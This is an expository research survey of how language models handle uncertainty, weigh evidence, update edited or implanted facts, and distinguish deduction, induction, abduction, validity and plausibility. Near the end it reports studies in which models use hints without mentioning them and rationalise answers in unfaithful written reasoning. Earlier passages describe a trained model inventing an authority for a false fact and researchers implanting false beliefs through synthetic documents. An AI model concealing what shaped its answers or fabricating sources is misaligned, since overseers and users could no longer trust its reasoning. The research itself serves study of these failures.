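A model can also be unsure when there is nothing more to know. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training would justify more than 50 per cent confidence in either heads or tails. A model that gives each of two cities a 50 per cent chance of being a country's capital lacks information.

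The standard way to separate the two considers many versions of a model with different weights θ, all compatible with the training data. For a question x and an answer y, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give it as

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x].

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty, and E is an average over the versions. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each version (chance), and I measures how much the versions disagree (ignorance). If two versions both give heads a probability of 0.5, the total of 1 bit is all chance. If one is certain that Australia's capital is Sydney and the other that it is Canberra, the total is also 1 bit, but it is all ignorance. A language model has too many weights for anyone to do this calculation in full. The output of a single version can be 50–50 in both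 cases.

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is unsure of the next token and the large one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. Linear probes on the small model's activations predicted where this would happen, and probes trained on one kind of text worked on others. This is direct evidence that activations contain information about whether uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from chance. However, the large model is an imperfect guide because it can be confidently wrong. It may also lack the same obscure facts as the small model, which would make missing knowledge look like chance.

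Coin tosses in sport would allow a cleaner test. A model might assign each team a 50 per cent chance of having won the toss before an obscure match, and the same chance of winning the toss before its next one. The first result could be looked up if a record exists, while the second toss hasn't happened yet. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish the two cases, controlling for tense and for how familiar the teams are.

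The boundary between chance and ignorance is not fixed, however. Liang and colleagues describe two classes of object that overlap on one measured feature but can be separated by measuring another, so what looked like chance turns out to be ignorance. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classes an ambiguous prompt as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, yet a model can often remove the ambiguity by asking the user what they meant. The same survey argues that two categories are too few, because an error in a chain of reasoning can involve both. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that well-curated questions leave little ambiguity, but concedes that the two kinds of uncertainty are difficult to separate fully.

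A model's probability can also be spread across answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways, which reflects neither ignorance nor chance. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a small Qwen model, which spread its probability over many phrasings of the same view on an opinion question. On a mathematics question, the model's sampled answers agreed on one wrong result, yet its activations lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. These are only two examples, but in the second, the activations indicated uncertainty that the sampled answers did not.

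## Do models keep track of the evidence behind an answer?

A person's confidence in a claim doesn't reveal how much evidence they have for it. Suppose Anna has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and Ben has seen another coin land heads 20 times in 40. If they began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, then after k heads in n tosses each of them should give heads on the next toss a probability of

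(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Anna and Ben both start with a 0.5 probability of heads. If the next toss lands heads, Anna's probability should rise to 0.60 (3/5), but Ben's only to about 0.51 (22/43). Ben's should rise less because he had more evidence, a difference that appears only when new evidence arrives.

Justification depends on the evidence behind an answer as well as on confidence, so researchers can't test for it just by asking a model how sure it is. Instead, they have given models new evidence to see how much their answers shift, and changed single facts to see whether related answers change too.

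### What an answer is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ran a coin test on nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. (This has nothing to do with the weights inside a network.) They gave the models beliefs by six routes:

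- a record of tosses in order;
- a summary of the numbers of heads and tails in such a record;
- a probability reported by a source with a stated history of accuracy;
- an instruction to assume a probability;
- a steering vector added to the activations;
- activations copied from the end of a long record into a short one.

They measured each belief by the probability the model gave to heads when it continued the sequence. They also asked the model either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer's responses would all imply the same probability.

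To measure weight, the researchers varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence (π) and in m new tosses (κ), and fitted

final answer = c + aπ + Sκ.

Here a is the influence the old evidence still has, S is the influence of the new evidence, and c is a constant. The weight of the old belief is

w = m · a/S.

An ideal observer who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. If a model had a = 0.4 and S = 0.2, the first 64 tosses would count only as much as 32 new ones.

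The nine models weighted 64 tosses the same as 20 to 53 new ones when shown the record, and the same as 9 to 151 when shown the summary. The correct weight is 64 in both cases. The table gives the weights for five of the larger models.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
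| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Layout also mattered. New tosses affected how Llama-3.1-8B continued the sequence when they were on a separate line, but not when they were added to the same line as the old record.

An observer who suspected that the coin's bias changes over time would be right to give old tosses less weight. That could explain why the records counted for less than 64, but it can't easily explain why Qwen3-32B gave the same summary a weight of 128 under one question and 42 under the other.

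### Looking back at the text

Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer without the evidence for it, and recalculate the weight of that evidence each time from the earlier text. In one experiment, the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record, and the record lost about 70 per cent of its weight. Llama-3.1-8B had already processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so hiding the early tosses should have had little effect if the model had been carrying a running total forward.

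Steering gave a similar result in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Adding a vector at the end of a record changed the prediction as much as a different record would have. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of that change remained in one model and 24 per cent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for real records. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the change in place, so the new evidence had removed it. The researchers also tried to increase a record's weight directly, using the average difference between activations on long and short records. In Llama, a short record then had the weight of 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a real long record.

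Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 earlier tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer was based on the wrong total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons first, and the researchers couldn't tell what Gemini had computed before it replied. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the corresponding record.

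Qwen3.8-27B doesn't fit the explanation well. After the new tosses, it kept 40 per cent of a steered change, compared with 29 per cent of a change produced by a real record, although no text supported the steered belief. This may be because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier text. It was the only model of this type that the researchers steered, so they couldn't separate the effect of its design from other differences. A model might also store the weight of evidence somewhere that their interventions didn't reach.

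Coin tossing leaves out much of what makes evidence hard to handle. Tosses are equal units that anyone can count, unlike a doctor's evidence that a patient has kidney disease. All of the evidence was also in the prompt, whereas a model's belief that Paris is in France rests on training text it can no longer access. Users can't easily talk the model out of this belief, so its parameters must store something that makes the belief resistant. Li and colleagues suggest comparing a model trained on examples of tosses with one trained directly on the resulting probability, but they did not do so.

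People don't weigh evidence perfectly either. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much of it there is.

### Good, bad and irrelevant evidence

Evidence also varies in quality. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, questions with different kinds of supporting text and asked how confident they were in their answers. On a Bayesian account, evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower confidence, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged. In the "right by luck" passages, the correct answer came from a guess or a vague memory. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

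| Text supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Supporting and conflicting | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right by luck | 90.2% | 88.0% |

The clearest departure from the Bayesian account is the fall in confidence after irrelevant text. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the models handle lucky evidence badly, because they use it to answer without treating it as unreliable. That seems too harsh given these figures. GPT-4o often followed the hint but was slightly less confident than with no text, which is a reasonable response to someone's vague memory. Lucky evidence did, however, raise confidence somewhat on two other measures, based on token probabilities and repeated answers.

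The averages also don't fit the theory well, because it concerns confidence in one fixed claim and the models reported confidence in whichever answer they gave. On arithmetic word problems, conflicting text raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence from 74 to 93 per cent while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent. The averages would not show whether the model had adopted the faulty working and lost all confidence in the answer it would otherwise have given, as it may have done.

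More recent results are mixed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that in a game where a prosecution and a defence present evidence, large models roughly follow Bayesian updating and respond more to stronger evidence. However, they deviate from Bayesian updating even when the prompt tells them to follow it. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of defeasible reasoning, found a bias towards earlier conclusions in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly said that new evidence weakened a conclusion but kept affirming it. This isn't always a mistake, since evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

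Models can also keep track of where a claim came from, at least while the source is in the prompt. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in an ordinary model's prompt and the model went along with it, the model almost always named the prompt as its source. Their training made the model do this less often, even though the source was still in the prompt. In one case, the trained model invented an authority for the false fact and dismissed the true one as out of date.

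### Changing one fact

A belief can also be evidence for other beliefs. In Doyle's truth maintenance system, when "Pip can fly" went OUT, the belief about the covered cage went OUT too. Researchers have looked for similar effects in language models by editing one fact, but the change often doesn't carry over to related facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives the example of a model that names a country's new prime minister after an edit but can't say which party the prime minister belongs to.

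Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, pointed out that it is often unclear what else a model should believe after an edit. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and lied about it, or the samples might have been rock for some other reason. To get definite answers, they trained a small model with 83 million parameters on claims about an artificial world where some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied made some jobs more likely. A Bayesian program calculated what the model should believe after each edit.

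Hase and colleagues edited facts about people in a language model. In the cases where another fact about the same person should also have changed, every edit succeeded, but the model got only 1 per cent of those other facts right. For example, one edit changed where a woman had studied, which made "politician" her most likely occupation, but the model didn't give that answer. The study is weak evidence about larger models because it used one editing method on a model that hadn't learned what words like "not" and "or" mean.

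Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. In a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, the best parameter-editing method scored 18 per cent on questions about a fact's consequences, while supplying the new fact as text scored 42 per cent. The edited model often went back to the old fact in its written reasoning.

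However, the edit also gave the right answer about the fact itself only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the text. Both methods therefore scored about half as well on consequences as on the fact itself. Much of the gap between the methods on consequences may come from edits that failed, rather than from a special difficulty in drawing conclusions from edited facts.

How a model learns a fact strongly affects whether it can use that fact to answer questions. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions like whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained on the same statement over and over often repeated the fact without answering the question.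 Their answers contained the fact 26 to 28 percentage points more often than they were fully correct. Training on 24 varied examples reduced this gap to 3 or 4 points.

Some of the varied examples stated consequences of the fact, so the models might have learned those directly. But when O'Neill and colleagues used only examples that asked for the fact or restated it, the gap still fell from 27 to 5 points. Varied training also helped models remember earlier facts. After learning 20 facts in a row, models trained on varied examples correctly answered 46 per cent of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 1 per cent for models trained by repetition. Some trace of the forgotten facts remained, because the models still gave statements of them a higher probability than before training.

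This fits the success Slocum and colleagues had in implanting beliefs with varied synthetic documents. A model that learned an inverse cube law of gravity from these documents even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The researchers identified the documents' diversity as a main reason the beliefs spread so widely.

Models can also build on some of the facts they already know better than on others. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) trained models on arbitrary facts about the emblems of places in a novel. The emblem was a crab for places in Europe and a zebra for places in Asia, but the training never mentioned continents. After learning that Paris had a crab, a model could work out the emblem of Munich only by using what it knew about where the cities are.

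Across 70 relations like this one, models could build on only some of the facts they could recall. The best predictor of whether they could do so was how accurately a linear probe could read the original fact before training, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in 11 models. When the researchers controlled for recall and three other factors, the correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82. A probe's success therefore predicts something about how a model can use a fact, but a correlation can't establish that the linear form makes the fact usable.

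Most of these experiments add a fact or replace one with another. There is less evidence on whether language models can withdraw a belief when its support disappears, but *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B confidently repeating a claim that had since been corrected. The model may never have seen the correction, or may have seen the original claim far more often. Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching a model two invented facts from different newspapers, then teaching it that one newspaper fabricated its stories. If the model kept track of its sources, it would come to doubt only the fact from that newspaper.

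### Are these answers justified?

Evidentialists and reliabilists would agree about some of these cases. Both can call an answer justified when a model writes out the counts of heads and tails and answers from them, because its reasons are available to it, its answer depends on them, and the method is accurate.

Evidentialists and reliabilists may disagree when the model answers immediately. Suppose the prompt reports 32 heads in 64 tosses, then 12 heads in 16 more. An ideal observer would give heads a probability of 0.55. An otherwise ideal observer who counted the 64 old tosses as 151 would say 0.52, and one who counted them as 9 would say 0.65. An evidentialist can object to both of these answers, because neither fits the evidence in the prompt. A reliabilist might accept 0.52 as close enough and reject 0.65.

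The two views differ more clearly when a model is steered. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know that a device in his head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Similarly, suppose a researcher always steered a model towards the correct probability. A simple reliabilist would say the model's belief is justified because the process reliably produces accurate beliefs, while an evidentialist would say it is not, because the model has no reason for it.

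Facts that a model recalls from training are harder for evidentialists to account for. The model can't consult the text it learned from, but people also forget how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and few philosophers would call their belief unjustified for that reason. Evidentialists often reply that seeming to remember something is itself evidence. Models have internal signals that partly distinguish recall from guesswork, and an evidentialist could count these as evidence too, provided that the model's answer depends on them. A reliabilist could consider the answer justified without such signals, as long as the model usually recalls the answers to that kind of question correctly.

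Reliabilism has its own difficulty with implanted beliefs. A model that learned from 40,000 documents that cakes bake at 450°F acquired this false belief in much the same way as its true beliefs about cooking. The belief is justified if the process is described as "learning what many varied documents agree on", which is fairly reliable, but not if it is described as "learning from documents that researchers made up to mislead the model". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists disagree about how to choose between such descriptions.

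## Do models separate kinds of inference, and validity from plausibility?

Whether an answer is justified also depends on the reasoning behind it, and different kinds of reasoning have different standards. For example, the conclusion that Tim and Harry have reconciled is a good abduction but would fail as a deduction. A careful reasoner therefore has to distinguish deduction, induction and abduction, and judge a conclusion's validity separately from its plausibility.

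### Three vectors for three kinds of inference

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in activation space for each kind of inference. They used a different dataset for each:

- Deduction: the model reads a paragraph of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain.
- Induction: the model reads several facts and writes a general rule that fits them.
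- Abduction: the model reads the beginning and end of a short story and chooses which of two events better explains what happened in between. This dataset is called ART.

They asked the model each question twice, once with a prompt meant to help it reason and once with a barer prompt. The helpful prompt for deduction, for example, listed argument forms such as modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; so Q"). They kept the questions the model got right with the helpful prompt and wrong with the barer one, averaged its activations over each response, and trained a linear probe to separate right responses from wrong ones. The probe's weights became the vector for that kind of inference.

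The table shows each model's scores before and after steering with the matching vector. The induction scores measure how closely the model's wording matches the correct rule, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.95 → 55.22 | 26.36 → 27.13 | 32.27 → 39.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.86 → 57.33 | 24.52 → 26.49 | 54.67 → 55.74 |
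| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.12 → 57.63 | 16.68 → 17.24 | 45.09 → 47.19 |

The cosines between the three vectors were mostly close to zero. Wang and Lei conclude that models represent the three kinds of inference in largely separate directions.

The steering gains are less reliable than the top row suggests. When the researchers averaged over five sampled answers instead of taking the most likely token each time, steering raised Llama's abduction score only from 39.01 to 39.10. The starting score of 32.27 is also odd, because guessing between two explanations would give about 50. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) measured 64.2 for Llama-3.1-8B on ART in their survey of abduction, *Wiring the 'Why'*. Something other than poor abduction, such as the layout of the answers, may have lowered the starting score, and steering may have partly corrected for this.

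The cosines are even weaker evidence. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations. Two directions will therefore look separate unless something makes them similar. Even two probes for deduction could have a cosine near zero if each had learned different quirks of its training text. The result needs a baseline, such as the cosine between deduction vectors from two different datasets.

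The kinds of inference also differed in subject matter, text length and answer form, any of which could have made the vectors different. Every successful response came from the helpful prompt and every failed one from the bare prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting traces of the prompt.

None of the probes compared one kind of inference with another, either. If the model had a clear signal for "this is a deduction" that was active on every deduction question, the deduction probe would not detect it, because the signal would be the same for right and wrong responses.

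A single shared ability would explain some of Wang and Lei's other results at least as well as three separate ones. Without steering, Llama solved 76.26 per cent of a set of arithmetic word problems. The deduction vector raised this to 78.31 per cent, the induction vector to 77.75 and the abduction vector to 78.24, even though solving such problems doesn't involve finding the best explanation. They also retrained the vectors with a reward for pointing in similar directions, while keeping each close to features associated with its own task. Steering then worked better on all three tasks. They did not test whether the deduction vector improves abduction, which would be the most direct check on whether each vector is specific to one kind of inference.

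### Keeping the facts the same

To separate the kind of inference from the dataset, researchers could build all three kinds from the same facts, as in this version of an example from Peirce:

- Deduction: all the balls in the bag are white, and these balls are from the bag, so these balls are white.
- Induction: these balls are from the bag, and these balls are white, so all the balls in the bag are white.
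- Abduction: all the balls in the bag are white, and these balls are white, so these balls are from the bag.

Researchers could train a probe to classify the kind of inference on some topics and wordings, then test it on others. An interchange intervention would be more informative. Researchers would give the model the two premises of the abduction and ask what must be true about where the balls came from. The right answer is that nothing follows. They would then copy in a slice of activations from a question on an unrelated topic, such as what would explain a wet street. If the answer changes to "from the bag", the slice carries the request for an explanation rather than the topic of the wet street, much as the routers in Steele and colleagues' experiments carried "according to Anna" or "in reality".

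### What follows and what explains

Behavioural comparisons often have the same problem with datasets. Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three studies and found median accuracies of 79.96 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 28.8 for induction. Scores vary even more within abduction, so these differences may not reflect three separate skills. In the survey's own tests, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 per cent on one set of problems about finding information missing from a set of rules, and 21.5 per cent on another. The survey suggests that the harder set often allows several good answers but is scored strictly.

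Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, used the same material to test abduction and deduction. They wrote 216 abduction problems and made 216 deduction problems from them by swapping the observation and the hypothesis. The model chose between a statement, its negation and "neither", which was the correct answer in half of the problems. The table combines their figures for the other two answers.

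| Model | Deduction: something follows | Deduction: neither | Abduction: something explains | Abduction: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 100% | 44% | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 97% | 94% | 55% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B, eight examples | 83% | 86% | 88% | 63% |

In one abduction problem, everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and some cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but this doesn't explain why they were made there, so the right answer is "neither". GPT-4 got all 108 problems of this type wrong, probably because it chose the statement that followed, as if the task were deduction. It also made the opposite mistake. In many of the deduction problems where nothing follows, the tempting answer is the one that abduction would give, and GPT-4 got more than half of that group wrong.

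A model that confuses what follows from a statement with what explains it would make mistakes in both directions. A bias against answering "neither" can't fully explain these mistakes, because GPT-4 used that answer correctly in 94 per cent of the relevant deduction problems once it had seen examples. Llama's results suggest that a model can learn much of the distinction from eight examples. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers limited them to ten tokens of output, so newer models that write out their reasoning may do much better.

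Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, in worlds of made-up categories. The models had to infer which category an individual belonged to (abduction) and which property all members of a category shared (induction). In simple worlds, all the models they compared scored above 80 per cent on both.

Their results in more complex worlds show that kinds of inference are hard to compare even when the facts are held fixed. With four levels of categories, Gemma 3 27B explained the observations in nearly half of the abductive questions. It succeeded on only about 10 per cent of the questions that required it to work out that one category belonged to another, which combines abduction and induction. But a model can answer the abductive questions just by searching for a category with the right property, without following the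 hierarchy. The gap may therefore reflect the amount of work involved rather than the kind of inference.

Sun and Saparov also checked whether models preferred simple explanations. Suppose rats and squirrels are rodents, and several rats and squirrels turn out to be mammals. The single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains this more simply than the pair "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals." The models often explained every observation without finding the simplest set of hypotheses, and this gap remained in GPT-5.4 and o3. Abduction involves looking for the best explanation, so a reasoner who accepts any explanation that fits has only part of the category.

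### Valid arguments with absurd conclusions

People tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions and accept invalid arguments with true ones, as the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported in 1983. For example, "all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming that there are canines, but its conclusion is absurd. "No dogs are cats and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on judgements of logic a content effect.

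In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights on arguments like these. They counted a conclusion as plausible if it was true in the real world. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly, with its accuracy after written reasoning in brackets.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
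|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% (98.7%) | 60.9% (93.1%) |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% (86.6%) | 98.0% (100%) |

They measured the content effect as

CE = ½[(A_vp − A_vi) + (A_ii − A_ip)],

where A is accuracy, the first subscript says whether the argument is valid (v) or invalid (i), and the second whether the conclusion is plausible (p) or implausible (i). For Qwen2.5-32B without written reasoning, this is ½(0.391 + 0.305), or about 0.35. A model whose verdicts depended only on plausibility would score 1. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 without written reasoning and from about 0 to 0.15 with it.

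### Are validity and plausibility the same direction?

Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed a vector for each concept from the activations just before the model answered. The validity vector was the average activation before "valid" answers minus the average before "invalid" answers. The plausibility vector came from a separate task in which the model labeled single statements "true" or "false". In the layers where both vectors could control the answers, their cosine similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two main models. The validity vector's cosine similarity with vectors for harmlessness and for whether one term is broader than another was between −0.17 and 0.13.

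The similarity also helped to predict the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the researchers fitted

CE = −0.26 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 × (1 if the model answered without written reasoning, 0 otherwise).

When the vectors' similarity is 0.1 higher, the content effect tends to be about 0.06 higher. This estimate is imprecise because the coefficient's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.01 and the data cover only ten models. Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without making the vectors reliably less similar, so their similarity can't be its only cause.

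Steering showed that the overlap can affect answers. The researchers always steered against the model's original answer. In nine of the ten models, the plausibility vector reversed more than three-quarters of validity judgements in at least one layer, and the validity vector had similar effects on plausibility judgements.

This doesn't establish that the models have one category where people have two. The vectors worked only in late layers, where a model is preparing its answer, and "valid" and "true" are both words for something being correct. The models might compute validity and plausibility separately and then feed both results into a shared signal for "correct". The harmlessness control is evidence against a general approval signal, but it doesn't test for a correctness signal, because harmlessness isn't a kind of correctness. Judgements of grammar would be a better control. Researchers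 could also have the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from question to question.

The debiasing experiment suggests that the models separate validity from plausibility to some degree. The researchers took the average activation on validity questions, subtracted the average on plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. (The paper also reports that this model's accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent, but it gives the same final figure for the model with written reasoning, so this may be a copying error.) Adding the difference should not have helped if the models did not distinguish the two questions internally.

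Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found more direct evidence that a model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully use. They stored a model's activations on arguments labelled valid or invalid. For each new argument, they found the stored activations most similar to the model's current ones and chose which direction to steer the model based on whether most of those came from valid arguments. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, this raised accuracy from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent and cut the content effect from 17.5 to 4 points.

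That information may be narrower than validity, because the stored arguments and the new ones came from the same set of templates. On a different test of deduction, a simpler version of the steering raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 53.6 to 56.4 per cent but lowered a Gemma model's from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

The strongest models show a related bias when they grade mathematics. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions but kept the right answers. They removed or shuffled steps, deleted information from the problem, or replaced the argument with a circular one. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a damaged solution that concluded he must have 20 trucks by the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium".

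All nine models solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. But when solutions had flawed reasoning and a correct final answer, GPT-5 detected only 51.6 per cent of them as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4 per cent. People who worked on an easier set solved 80.8 per cent of the problems and detected 74.5 per cent of the flawed solutions. The models detected at least 97.4 per cent of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. In experiments on open models, replacing the activations for the correct final answer with those for a wrong one reversed many verdicts, which shows that the answer influenced their judgement of the reasoning.

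However, many of these flaws don't make an argument logically invalid. If someone deletes a step from a correct solution, the answer still follows from the problem. People were also close to chance at noticing missing steps. The experiment mainly tests whether models check that the written steps justify the answer. A model could fail this test and still distinguish valid from invalid inferences.

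### Does a shared error mean a shared category?

People and models are both swayed by plausible conclusions, but this shared bias doesn't show that they share a concept of validity, or that they both lack one. People who accept a bad argument about dogs can often see the mistake when someone replaces the words with letters, which suggests that they have the concept and that the content interfered with their use of it. Written reasoning has a similar effect on models, raising Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on valid arguments with absurd conclusions from 60.9 to 93.1 per cent.

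There is also some evidence of interference inside models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises earlier work that identified a circuit for syllogisms, which suppresses the term shared by the premises and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. Other attention heads, which carry beliefs about the world, can contaminate the result. This looks more like a mechanism for logical form that beliefs can disrupt than a single category that mixes validity with plausibility.

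Plausibility also seems to bias people and models differently. Evans, Barston and Pollard found that it affected people's verdicts more when the argument was invalid. Averaging Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures for ten models answering without written reasoning gives a gap between plausible and implausible conclusions of about 34 percentage points for valid arguments, but only 13 for invalid ones. People were especially prone to accept invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, whereas the models' bias showed mainly in rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions, although they still accepted about 64 per cent of these. The two experiments used different arguments, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same ones.

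Even if models' bias closely matched humans', the two could have different causes. Many psychologists explain the human bias by a fast, intuitive process that competes with a slower, analytical one. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models acquire their bias because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. If so, a model trained on many valid arguments with false premises should be less biased, which researchers could test.

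Shared errors in abduction are ambiguous too. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared 120 people with eight models on 160 ART questions. In one question, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. People answered 82.5 per cent correctly on questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong.

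Arthur takes such shared errors as a sign that the models are reasoning rather than recalling answers. But people were close to chance on the questions the model missed, and some of those questions may have two equally good explanations or a wrong answer key. On such questions, people and models would make the same "errors" even if they reasoned differently. To rule this out, researchers could ask a second group of people to justify their choices without a time limit, and keep only the questions where that group agreed on the official answer.

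## Does a model's written reasoning show the categories it uses inside?

Models that reason in writing often use epistemic vocabulary. A model might write, "I recall that Canberra is the capital, therefore the answer isn't Sydney, but let me verify that." Read literally, this describes a memory, a deduction and a plan to check, but models learn such phrases from human text and could produce them whatever their activations were doing.

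A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning, as it did when models wrote out counts of coin tosses and answered from the total. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An answer can depend on reasoning that isn't faithful. For example, a model may write "I recall that Canberra is the capital" and rely on that sentence for its next step, even if it guessed the capital.

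### Hints that go unmentioned

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning omits a cause of the answer. In an early result of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models rationalised answers they had taken from superficial cues in the prompt, as summarised in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024).

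*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later tests. One found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but that test used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. In another, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

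That gap could arise even if the model wasn't concealing its use of the helpful hints. The model has a reason to discuss a hint that conflicts with its own working, but a hint that agrees may make no difference to its answer. The low figure would be stronger evidence of unfaithfulness if it covered only puzzles the model fails without the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without planted hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions, such as yes to both "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?", with a plausible argument each time. If this happens systematically, something neither argument mentions, such as a preference for saying yes, is probably affecting the answers. Models trained to reason at length were again more faithful,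 but not entirely.

### When the text has to do the work

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning itself, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that models could still reach the right answer. In those cases the model evidently didn't need the text. But the results of such tests vary with the model and the task, so written reasoning can still be defended. In a 2025 post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argue that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful" (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

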